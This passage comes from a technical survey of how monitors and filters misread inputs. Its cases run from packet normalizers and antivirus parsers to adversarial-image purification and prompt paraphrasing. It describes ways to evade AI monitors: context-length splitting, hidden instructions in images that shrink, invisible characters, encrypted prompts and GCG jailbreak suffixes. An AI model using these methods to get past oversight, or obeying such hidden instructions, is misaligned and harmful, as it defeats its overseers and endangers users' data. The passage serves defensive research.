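Once the monitor depends on the normalizer, an attacker has a reason to attack the normalizer itself, for example by filling its memory. The normalizer has to store a packet's fragments until the last one arrives, so an attacker can keep sending fragments of packets that are never completed. Handley and colleagues limit the memory for fragments and delete the oldest ones when that memory is full. Records of open connections are harder to limit, because deleting one may disrupt legitimate work. When memory runs short, their normalizer starts a new record only after a computer inside the network has sent something on that connection, because an outside attacker cannot easily fake such traffic in bulk.

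An attacker can also try to overload the processor. With every check switched on, norm handled about 101,000 packets of ordinary traffic a second on a cheap computer from 2001. The researchers then broke the same traffic into tiny fragments, and as they shuffled the fragments more widely, norm's speed on them fell by about half. Overloading the processor is less dangerous than exhausting memory, because the normalizer forwards packets more slowly but doesn't let ambiguities through.

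The third weakness is a cold start. A normalizer that has just restarted has no record of connections that were already open. If it blocks them, it cuts off everyone using them, and if it accepts them, it may fill its memory with records of connections that don't exist. An attacker may be able to cause a restart by exploiting a bug, or can keep a connection open until the next routine restart. The proposed solution is to check with the protected computer. When a packet from outside belongs to no known connection, the normalizer strips out its contents and forwards the rest as a harmless query. If the connection is real, the computer's reply confirms it, and the sender will transmit the missing contents again.

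Ptacek and Newsham described a similar problem. A monitor can't keep records of silent connections forever, so an attacker can send half of an attack, wait until the monitor has deleted its record, and then send the rest. An AI monitor with a limited context length may be open to the same kind of attack if the evidence is spread over a session longer than the monitor can read at once.

Because of these attacks, it matters what happens when a protective component stops working. It fails open if traffic continues without protection, and fails closed if traffic stops. A passive intrusion detection system always fails open because it only reads copies of the traffic, so an attacker who crashes it can proceed as if it weren't there. A normalizer can fail closed because every packet has to pass through it, but then anyone who can overload it can cut the whole site off from the internet. Ptacek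 and Newsham pointed out that automatic blocking can backfire similarly, because an attacker can forge an attack that appears to come from an innocent address and cause the monitor to block it.

The same choice applies to AI monitors. A monitor that reviews logs after an agent has acted fails open by design, while one that must approve each action can fail closed, which means stopping the agent whenever the monitor is down. A preprocessing fault can also leave a monitor running on less evidence without anyone noticing. This happened when the software for Codex replaced an overlong transcript with a one-line placeholder and the reviewer kept issuing verdicts. Failing closed would have meant treating the missing transcript as a reason to stop.

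### Analysing every reading in parallel

A monitor that can't determine how the receiver will interpret an input could analyse every possible interpretation. Handley and colleagues call this bifurcating analysis. At each ambiguity, the monitor splits its analysis in two and follows both versions, raising an alarm if either contains an attack.

Tracking every possible reading of the input works well if the uncertainty is about a single fact that doesn't change. In Telnet, an old system for logging in to remote computers, the receiving computer determines whether the backspace or the delete character erases the last letter typed. The monitor can keep one version of the text for each possibility, and one of them will remain correct however much the user types.

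The method becomes impractical if each packet brings a new ambiguity, because every independent choice doubles the number of versions. In an example from Handley and colleagues, eight packets offer two candidates for each of four letters, so the receiver could end up with "root", "nice", "rice", "noot" or any of 12 other strings. Thirty such choices produce more than a billion versions. The attacker needs only one extra packet for each doubling, while the monitor's work grows with the number of versions.

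Running an AI monitor once more on a cleaned copy of the input is practical, but trying every combination of possible decodings for the suspicious passages would take too much compute.

### File formats and antivirus scanners

File formats are messier than network headers, which have a limited number of fields described in public standards. Jana and Shmatikov found 45 attacks that exploit cases where an antivirus scanner reads a file differently from the program that opens it. All 36 scanners they tested were vulnerable to some of the attacks. One attack worked against 35 of them, so running several scanners on each file would have done little to stop it.

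The attacks fall into two classes. In a chameleon attack, the scanner infers the wrong file type and then checks for the wrong viruses or in the wrong places. In a werewolf attack, the scanner gets the type right but parses the file's internal structure incorrectly, for example by misjudging where one part ends and the next begins. Both classes change only the data that describes the file, not the virus.

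Writing a better parser is difficult because it is often unclear what the parser should do with a damaged file. Format standards often don't cover such files, and real programs try to open them anyway. Jana and Shmatikov made an archive whose header gave the wrong length for the file inside and opened it with three Linux programs. 7-Zip could not extract the contents, while GNU tar extracted them with a warning. File Roller, a graphical front end for GNU tar, failed because it treated the warning as an error. A scanner therefore cannot match the behavior of all three programs.

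Rejecting every file that breaks the standard is impractical, because up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation have some structural anomaly. But it is also unsafe for the scanner to accept more than the standard allows. Many scanners don't verify an archive's checksums, the numbers that show whether data has been damaged. This seems reasonable because it should only lead to more scanning, but Jana and Shmatikov found that it created new discrepancies with programs that do verify checksums, which attackers could exploit.

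If *n* programs might open a file, the scanner has to check every reading *S₁(x), …, Sₙ(x)*. Each program adds only one reading, but the scanner needs an exact copy of that program's parser, including its bugs, and the copy has to be updated with every release. A scanner on a mail server may have no record of which programs its users have. Large projects have struggled to copy just one parser. Of 743 compatibility bugs between OpenOffice and Microsoft Office, 238 came from file processing.

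Normalization helps less with files than with network traffic, because the normalizer has to parse a file before rewriting it and may misread it just as the scanner would. Jana and Shmatikov consider normalization infeasible for all but the simplest formats. They see more promise in letting the scanner use the receiving program's parser. The open-source scanner ClamAV resisted two of their attacks on compressed files because it used essentially the same decompression code as the program that opens them.

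A scanner can also wait until parsing is over. If it checks files as the user opens them, it doesn't need to read the archive, because the user has already unpacked the infected file onto the disk. This doesn't work for a Word document, whose parsed form stays inside the word processor, or for a file that attacks the parser itself. Jana and Shmatikov therefore propose splitting programs like word processors in two. A parser with very few permissions would read the file and send the result to the scanner, and only an approved result would reach the rest of the program.

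Few products seem to have closed the gap since then. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes disagreements between programs that read ZIP archives, and Gmail was among the vendors that paid the researchers rewards for reporting them. *WAFFLED* (2025) found the same kind of disagreement between web applications and the firewalls that inspect requests to them. In 2026, researchers published a technique called Zombie ZIP, which uses archives whose declared structure doesn't match their contents. It evades 95% of antivirus products according to Tom's Hardware (*Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus*, 2026) and 98% according to the security vendor OPSWAT (*Into the Breach*).

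### Gmail's learned file router

Gmail uses a neural network called Magika, instead of hand-written rules, to guess each file's type and choose a scanner for it. Google reported that this improved accuracy by 12% and let it send 11% more files to specialized scanners for malicious documents. But the semantic gap remained, because Magika guesses from 1,536 bytes, while the recipient's computer uses its own rules to decide how to open the file.

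Nasr and colleagues used optimization to find what was in effect a chameleon attack on Magika. They first listed the bytes in each file that can change without affecting how the file works, such as comments in a PDF. They then used the network's published parameters to calculate which of these bytes most influenced its classification, changed one, and repeated the process. Changing 13 bytes gave them the 90% success rate on seven common file types.

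Gmail also applies ordinary rules to file names, which complicated their demonstration on the live service. It blocks any attachment ending in .exe and appears to send anything ending in .pdf straight to the PDF scanner, so the researchers had to remove the .pdf ending before Magika's guess had any effect. They also picked a malicious PDF that popular scanners didn't recognize, to get past the quick signature check. The altered file arrived, and a standard Ubuntu computer still opened it as a PDF. On other systems, the victim might have had to restore the ending first, so the practical danger was smaller than the 90% suggests.

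The researchers then looked for a defence that would work against an attacker who could study the public version of Magika. Retraining the private copy from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of a 10-byte attack to 35% when the attacker prepared it on only one substitute model. An attacker who trained many substitutes and looked for changes that fooled all of them did almost as well as one with the real parameters. Using many substitutes also weakened several other defences, including a different network design and a secret choice of which bytes to read. Training Magika on attacked files helped only against attacks that changed no more bytes than the training attacks did. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attacks changed 10 bytes, and to below 90% when they changed 15.

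The version Google deployed scrambles the 1,536 bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard cipher that normally repeats its scrambling operation many times. After a single round, enough of the pattern remains for a network trained on scrambled bytes to recognize file types, but a change to one byte spreads to others in ways the attacker can't predict without the key. More rounds would hide more of the pattern but significantly reduce accuracy. The scrambling takes less than a millionth of a second per file, and because it affects only the router's copy, the recipient gets the original attachment.

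Attackers who trained 512 substitute models with other keys succeeded against this version 20% of the time by changing 50 bytes. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the attacker who needed only 13 bytes had the target's exact parameters and these attackers did not. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has the key, or who can make many queries to the live system, could still succeed. Changing 50 bytes is also easy, since in most common formats an attacker can free up more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes. When enough bytes change, even random changes can mislead the router.

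The researchers wanted the router to stop being the easiest part of Gmail's malware detection to attack, a more modest aim than a complete defence. The results suggest they achieved this against attackers who rely on the public model. The new version still predicts the file type independently of the recipient's computer, so the semantic gap between them remains.

### Images that change when they shrink

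AI systems often shrink large images before the model reads them, calculating each new pixel from several original ones. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023), the root cause of image-scaling attacks is that common methods don't give every original pixel equal weight. An attacker who alters only the influential pixels can make an image that looks ordinary at full size but becomes a different image when shrunk. The attack doesn't depend on which model comes next, because the model receives a clear picture of whatever the attacker chose.

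Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) used image scaling to hide written instructions in images. The attack worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on the AI agent Genspark. In one demonstration, a user gave an innocent-looking picture to Gemini's command-line tool, which sent the user's calendar data to an outside email address. The tool was configured to take such actions without asking for confirmation. Trail of Bits first had to work out how each product shrank images, much as a network attacker has to identify the receiver's operating system.

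Here the system does the preprocessing. A person who checks the full-size image judges *m(x)*, while the model acts on *s(T(x))*. The gap can also help someone get forbidden images past an automated filter. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out that a machine may check only the reduced version and mark it as harmless, and people may then be shown restricted content.

Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If they must shrink an image, it recommends showing the user the version the model will get. Both measures make the monitor and the model work from the same picture, as Handley and colleagues' normalizer does for packets. Trail of Bits considers neither sufficient, and says it is more important that text inside an image can never start a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval.

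### Hidden characters and encrypted text

Invisible characters create a similar gap between a human reviewer and a model, because the software that splits text into tokens can process them like any other characters (*Out of Sight*, 2026).

An in-line filter can delete these characters, but its designers have to decide which ones count as invisible. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It found that 130 had no visible effect in any of the three, but cautioned that other programs might display some of them. So whether a character is hidden depends on the reviewer's software, just as the meaning of overlapping fragments depends on the receiver's operating system.

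The gap also depends on what the model can decode. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests whether models follow instructions written in invisible characters, and varies how much the model is told about the encoding, from no hint to the complete rules. A small monitor may be unable to decode a message that the more capable model it protects can read. Upgrading the model without upgrading the monitor may therefore open a semantic gap.

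Deleting characters and limiting image sizes are normalizations in Handley and colleagues' sense, and they work because someone can list the cases. Ordinary language has no header fields to check one by one and no standard that defines what a sentence must mean to every model. A language model could rewrite the text more plainly, but it might follow instructions in the text instead.

If a prompt is encrypted, the monitor can't read it in plain form unless it can decrypt the text too. In August 2026, Townsend (*Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*) and SC Media (*New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*) reported that AI systems had followed instructions that were still encrypted when safety filters scanned them. A filter that reads input once, as static text, correctly finds nothing recognizably harmful, because the instructions become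 readable only later, when the model decrypts them.

Jana and Shmatikov's advice to scan after parsing also applies here. If a tool decrypts the text and the monitor can inspect the tool's output, the monitor could read the decrypted text before the model acts on it. If the model decrypts the text internally, there may be no such output, and the monitor has to judge the model's next action, as auto mode's classifier does with planted instructions that it never sees.

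## Image transformations as a defence, and how they were broken

An attacker can fool an image classifier even when there is no semantic gap, by changing a photograph's pixels very slightly in a carefully chosen pattern. A person notices nothing, but the classifier may give the altered photograph, called an adversarial example, a completely different label. Because the changes are so small, compressing, cropping or denoising the image first seemed likely to remove them. Researchers have proposed many such preprocessing stages since 2017, and others have broken most of the well-known ones.

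### How to fool an image classifier

To make "very slightly" measurable, researchers set a maximum distance between the original image and the altered one, called the attacker's budget. A common budget lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another limits the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little.

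An attacker who has the classifier's parameters can calculate its gradient, which shows whether raising each colour value slightly would increase or decrease the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeats one step many times:

*xᵢ₊₁ = Π(xᵢ + α · sign ∇L(f(xᵢ), y))*

Here *f* is the neural network, *y* is the correct label, and *L* is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker moves every colour value by a small amount *α* in the direction that raises the loss. The operation *Π* then pulls any value that has moved beyond the budget back to the limit. In tests by Wesego and Rooshenas (*TARO*, 2026), an attack of this type reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 95% to zero on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

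A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly under attack. Any measured figure is an upper limit, because a better attack may lower it.

A website that scans uploads for forbidden pictures faces the same problem. The uploader takes a picture the scanner would block and alters it until the scanner allows it, but to visitors it still looks like the original. In the notation above, the scanner is *m* and any cleaning step in front of it is *T*.

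### Five transformations

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five cleaning steps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One step takes 30 random crops of the image, enlarges them and averages the classifier's answers. The cropping and enlarging move the attacker's pattern out of position. Two other steps, reducing each colour to eight levels and applying JPEG compression, should erase small variations.

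The other two steps rebuild the image. Total variance minimization randomly drops about half the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image that fits the rest. Image quilting replaces every small patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches, all taken from clean photographs. The finished picture contains no pixels that the attacker has touched, but the attacker still has some influence over it because the software chooses patches that resemble the altered image.

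Guo and colleagues expected total variance minimization and quilting to be hard to attack because both methods make random choices and have no usable gradient. The best defences stopped 60% of attacks by an attacker who had the classifier's parameters, and 90% of attacks by one who did not. However, the attacker with the parameters did not know that the transformation existed, so the 60% shows only that the transformations disrupt patterns designed for an undefended classifier.

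### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argued that many defences seemed strong only because they deprived the standard attacks of a useful gradient. The adversarial examples still existed, but the attacks could no longer find them. They described three ways in which a defence can obfuscate its gradients:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding.
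- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices, so the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur when the defence runs a network many times in a row, feeding each output into the next run. Over so many steps, the gradient may shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use.

Rounding shows how an attacker can get past a shattered gradient. Suppose a stage rounds each colour value, from 0 to 1, to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels. A value of 0.48 becomes 3/7, or about 0.43. Raising it to 0.481 gives the same result, so the derivative is zero and the attacker can't tell whether to raise or lower the value.

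The remedy, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), treats the two directions of the calculation differently. Going forward, the attacker runs the image through the real stage *g* and then through the network *f*. Going backward, the attacker calculates the gradient through the network as usual, but replaces the stage with a similar function that does have a derivative. A cleaning stage is supposed to return almost the same image, *g(x) ≈ x*, so the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing and has a derivative of 1. This gives

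*∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)*

In the rounding example, the attacker checks whether the network's error would grow if the rounded value were higher. If so, the attacker raises the original value a little and repeats. Once the original value passes 0.5, the stage rounds it up to 4/7, or about 0.57. The attacker has changed the original value by about 0.02, but the rounded value has changed by 0.14.

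The stand-in makes each step of the attack slightly inaccurate, so the attack may need more steps. The attacker must still use the real preprocessing stage in the forward direction. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward directions, the attack became much weaker or failed completely, because it was no longer optimised against the real defence.

For a random stage, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the random choices. The method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), uses the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

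*∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]*

Here *t* is a randomly chosen transformation. At each step, the attacker might run the image through 30 random versions of the stage, calculate a gradient for each, and move in the average direction. The attacker needs to know the range of possible transformations, but not which one the defender will use. Quilting and total variance minimization are both random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues combined EOT with BPDA.

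They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference whose designers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that they would hold against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets that the designers themselves had set. Five of the seven changed the image before the classifier read it, and the attacks reduced the accuracy of four of these to below 10%:

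| Preprocessing stage | Robust accuracy in the designers' tests | Robust accuracy against the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards what a generative model considers likely | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |

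The attacker could also choose a wrong label in advance and make the classifier output it every time, despite Guo and colleagues' transformations. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

The designers of the random resizing defence had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT needed only a sample of those choices.

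Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken, also changes the image first, replacing it with a similar one that a generative network can produce. Its designers assumed that such images would be safe, but Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among them. A perfect version of the stage would leave these examples unchanged. The real stage is imprecise and disturbed many of them, which helped limit the attack's success rate to 45%. Other sanitizers could have the same weakness, because an input can closely resemble what a generative model produces and still be harmful.

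The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples instead of cleaning its input. The better one kept 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Thermometer encoding's designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80%, but the new attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieved alone. They had trained the classifier against a weak attack that worked poorly against the encoding, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

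### Why randomness doesn't save a stage

A random preprocessing stage is most useful if no single input fools the classifier under nearly all of the stage's random choices. Athalye and colleagues tested this against random resizing, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the wrong label ten times out of ten. The attack still succeeded on every image.

One reason is that averaging removes the randomness. *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines a classifier by its average output over the random transformation *T*, *F(x) = E[f(T(x))]*. Although *T* is random, *F* always gives the same output for the same image. An attacker who can estimate *F* has a fixed target, as with any ordinary classifier.

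The attacker may not need to estimate the average at each step. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attack on Guo and colleagues' transformations with only one random choice per step. It succeeded 99% of the time with 1,000 gradient calculations, while the original attack had used 30,000 to reach 100%. An attack that takes many small steps already averages over many random choices. The same approach broke four other random defences, with success rates between 96% and 100%.

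A stage with much more randomness creates a different problem, because the classifier must still work on ordinary images after the stage distorts them. Engineers usually retrain the classifier on transformed images until its predictions no longer depend on which transformation was randomly chosen. In the ideal case, *F(t(x)) = F(x)* for every image *x* and every transformation *t*, where *F* is the classifier. But then the stage doesn't change any predictions, including those for adversarial examples, so it offers no protection.

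Gao and colleagues illustrate this with items that each consist of a single number. One class averages +1 and the other −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds a random number to each item, which averages 1 and so also shifts the data. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to match the shift, and a majority vote over many runs then removes the remaining randomness. If the added number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move each item by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

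| | Correct without an attack | Share of those that stay correct under attack | Correct both before and under attack, out of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random stage, original classifier | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random stage, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random stage, retrained classifier, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column shows robustness as Gao and colleagues measure it. By this measure, the random stage helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as the classifier recovers its ordinary accuracy. A majority vote over enough runs makes the system equivalent to the undefended classifier. The last column shows that the early benefit was misleading. A larger share of the initially correct items survived the attack, but the stage caused so many errors of its own that fewer items stayed correct overall.

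Experiments with real images showed the same trade-off. BaRT, which applies up to 25 random transformations in a row, stood for three years before other researchers broke it. Gao and colleagues tested versions with up to six transformations and found that retraining raised the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images to above 90%, but also the attack success rate to nearly 100%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), a re-evaluation of many defences, likewise concluded that randomness rarely helps unless a defence uses it in a principled way.

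Random preprocessing stages do make attacks harder for someone who knows little about the transformations and can make only a few queries. Some attackers of a real monitor are in that position, such as one who plants a document and never learns what happened to it.

The argument about retraining doesn't depend on images, so it also applies to text monitors. If a monitor gives every paraphrase of a message the same verdict as the original, paraphrasing the message first doesn't change the verdict. The paraphrasing stage matters only when the two verdicts differ, as with 15 of the 100 messages in the earlier example. A useful stage would change the verdict on attacks but not on other messages, which Gao and colleagues recommend as a goal for future defences.

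### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it little by little, gave the idea of cleaning images a second chance. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one as a preprocessing stage called DiffPure. It first mixes the attacked image *xₐ* with noise *ε*:

*x(t\*) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε*

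The diffusion model then removes the noise, which should also remove the attacker's pattern. The value *t\** sets how long the mixing lasts, and *α* falls as *t\** grows. Nie and colleagues proved that the added noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. But noise also makes pictures of cats and dogs more alike, and too much of it destroys the information the classifier needs. So *t\** has to be large enough to erase the attack but small enough to keep the subject of the picture.

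On CIFAR-10, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 71%, compared with 65% for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same design that used no extra training data. Nie and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks, but computing an exact gradient would have needed an impractical amount of memory because DiffPure runs a large network many times for each image. They therefore estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation numerically.

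*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that the adjoint method's gradient estimate was too poor to guide a strong attack. Lee and Kim instead calculated the gradient through a shorter denoising process that removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps. This lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 74% with the adjoint method to 47%. GDMP, a similar defence that its designers had tested with BPDA, fell from 76% to 24%. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion. The classifier had 49% robust accuracy with SODEF and 54% without it.

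BPDA had made GDMP look more robust than it was because BPDA's simplest stand-in for a defence, a function that returns the image unchanged, is a poor approximation of diffusion. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this function approximates blurring and JPEG compression well because they change an image so little. Diffusion purifiers make large changes even to clean images. When an image has been attacked, they rarely restore the original and tend to smooth the attacker's changes instead of reversing them.

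Later tests removed more of the obstacles to attacking diffusion-based purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed the failure of earlier attacks to unusable gradients, memory costs and randomness, and designed an attack to overcome all three. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients, recalculating intermediate results to save memory, and found that DiffPure and GDMP did worse than their designers had claimed. *ADBM* (2024) argued that an earlier full-gradient test had used too few attack steps or random samples.

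The most damaging results come from *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024), which challenged the idea that purification pulls every image back towards natural ones. The denoiser is a neural network with its own weaknesses, and *DiffBreak* proved that an attack using the full gradient steers it towards producing images that the classifier will mislabel. An attacker can therefore make the cleaning stage produce an adversarial pattern instead of having to get one past it.

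They also found faults in all the earlier software for calculating exact gradients. In some programs, for example, rounding caused the forward and backward calculations to use slightly different time steps. Another defence, MimicDiffusion, had a reported robust accuracy of 93%, but the attack used to test it had missed the only route by which the input influenced the result. Robust accuracy fell to 3% when they used the correct gradient and counted the attack as successful if any of 128 purifications failed.

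How researchers count successful attacks matters as much as the gradient. DiffPure adds different noise every time, so an image that fails to fool the classifier once may succeed on the next attempt. Wang, Fu and colleagues argued in *DiffHammer* (2024) that testing only one purification underestimates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the same image. Kassis and colleagues point out that spam filters and scanners for illegal images often keep no record of earlier attempts, so attackers can retry as often as they like. They propose purifying each image several times and taking a majority vote, which makes retrying less useful but multiplies the computation needed.

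DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 fell as the tests improved, although the classifiers and image samples varied somewhat between studies:

| Test | When the attack succeeds | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, estimated gradient | One purification fails | 71% |
| Lee and Kim, better estimate | One purification fails | 47% |
| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradient | Any of 10 purifications fails | 17% |
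| Kassis and colleagues, exact gradient | The majority vote of 10 fails | 39% |
| Kassis and colleagues, smooth changes | The majority vote of 128 fails | 3% |

In the last test, the attacker changed neighbouring pixels together, because the random noise in DiffPure dilutes smooth changes less than isolated ones. The test also limited how different the image could look, according to a standard measure of visual similarity, instead of limiting the change to each colour value as usual. The 3% result therefore doesn't refute a claim about the usual limit. But the limit on visible change is more realistic for an image scanner, since an uploader cares whether people can recognize the picture rather than how far each colour value has moved.

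By 2025, researchers broadly accepted that the early figures were too high. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews two re-evaluations that reached this conclusion. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14% for a diffusion purifier after 100 attack steps, in a small test on 64 images.

Researchers have continued to propose new purifiers. *NADD* (2026) tests its purifier with Lee and Kim's approximate gradient, although Kassis and colleagues had already shown that exact gradients make attacks stronger. TARO instead adjusts the image repeatedly, comparing the diffusion model's outputs for it at several noise levels. Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO against the smooth changes from *DiffBreak*, which had reduced standard diffusion purifiers to 0%. A version of TARO that also models typical attack patterns kept 90%, and an earlier method by the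 same researchers kept 85%.

These are the best results so far against that attack, but they come from the designers' own tests on 64 images. The version without the model of attack patterns had 88% robust accuracy when the attack used an approximate gradient, but only 71% in a stricter test where a different attack went through the whole process. The version with the model stayed at about 87% in both. TARO's results are promising but not yet a reason to rely on it, since MimicDiffusion's figure was just as high before outsiders corrected the test.

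### Randomized smoothing

One random preprocessing method comes with a mathematical guarantee. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no change smaller than a certain radius can alter this label. The radius is

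*R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p_B* is the probability that it gets the second most common one. The function *Φ⁻¹* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and the classifier gives one label to 99% of the noisy copies and another to the remaining 1%. Since *Φ⁻¹*(0.99) is about 2.33 and *Φ⁻¹*(0.01) is about −2.33,

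*R ≈ 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16*

The proof works because small changes to the image have little effect on the set of noisy copies. The copies form a bell-shaped cloud around the image, and changing the image shifts the whole cloud. If the shift is small compared with *σ*, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the copies the classifier might see could have come from either. In this example, a change of size 0.5 can lower the winning label's share by at most 8 percentage points, from 99% to 91%. The change would have to reach 1.16 before the share could fall to half.

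This argument doesn't rely on gradients or any particular attack, so a cleverer attacker can't overturn it. It is also consistent with Gao and colleagues' criticism of random stages. They attacked smoothed classifiers too and found them weaker after retraining, but their attacks used changes much larger than the radius. They acknowledge that smoothing still certifies individual decisions.

However, the guarantee is narrow. The radius is a Euclidean distance, with each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 1.16 covers changing one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, a distance of 1, but not turning one black pixel white, which changes three colour values and has a distance of √3, or about 1.73. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the guarantee covers less than one of the 255 steps per colour value, about a tenth of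 the common budget of 8 steps.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation, because the defender doesn't know *p_A* and has to estimate it by classifying noisy copies of the image. Even if every copy gets the same label, the defender needs 688 of them to be 99.9% confident that *p_A* is at least 0.99. Kassis and colleagues note that certified versions of diffusion purification need thousands of samples per image and protect only against small changes. More noise would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognize, which usually lowers *p_A*.

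Finally, the guarantee is that the label will not change within the radius, not that the label is correct. If a smoothed scanner wrongly allows a forbidden picture, it is also guaranteed to allow every picture within the radius around it. The certificate is therefore useful against someone who has to stay close to an image that the scanner already blocks, but not against someone who is free to use a different picture.

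### Why the guarantee doesn't carry over to rewritten text

Someone writing to a text monitor can usually reword a message freely. A request for help with a weapon can take thousands of forms that share hardly any words. An attacker who wants the answer has no reason to stay close to a version that the monitor blocks, so a guarantee about nearby messages doesn't cover most of the attacker's options.

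It is also unclear what "nearby" should mean for text. Slightly changing a pixel's brightness leaves a picture looking the same, so distance between images is a reasonable, if imperfect, measure of whether people will see a difference. Text has no comparable measure, since adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a good paraphrase may preserve the meaning and change nearly every word.

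Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, and engineers could add noise to those numbers and certify a radius around them. But an attacker chooses whole tokens, and replacing even one may move the numbers outside that radius. The certificate would mainly cover numbers that don't correspond to any token, so an attacker couldn't enter them as text.

Another option is to measure distance by counting changed words, and to replace the bell-shaped noise with random deletions or substitutions. A similar proof can then guarantee that a limited number of word changes won't alter the verdict. This may be useful if an attacker can add only a short string to someone else's text. But a guarantee that covers any three changes in a 40-word request doesn't apply when the attacker rewrites 30 of the words, even if the meaning stays the same.

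## Rewriting prompts before a model or classifier reads them

An attacker can reword a request to get it past a monitor. A defender can also add a preprocessing stage that rewrites every prompt before it reaches the model, which may break attacks that depend on their exact wording. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on jailbreaks written by a program in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

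A program called GCG adds a 20-token suffix to a forbidden request. Over 500 rounds, it swaps tokens in the suffix and keeps the swaps that make the model more likely to comply. The finished suffix looks like gibberish to a person. It depends on its exact tokens, so even a small change may stop it from working.

### Four kinds of rewriting

Jain and colleagues used a one-line instruction to have ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt, and the protected model answered the paraphrase. The method relies on the paraphrase keeping the request but losing whatever made the attack work.

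Retokenization splits the same text into different tokens. A model that normally reads "studying" as one token can also read it as "study" and "ing". Jain and colleagues made random splits like this throughout the prompt. They assumed that the attack needs a particular combination of tokens, while the model can understand ordinary words however they are split.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not, and SmoothLLM returns one of the answers that agree with the majority. The idea comes from randomized smoothing, but the guarantee depends on the assumption that the attack suffix is "k-unstable", which means that it stops working once *k* or more of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025)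 points out that the jailbreak then has to fail for every suffix that differs in at least *k* places.

Let *α* be the probability that one edited copy fails to jailbreak the model, and *N* the number of copies. The defence succeeds if at least half the copies fail, which has the probability

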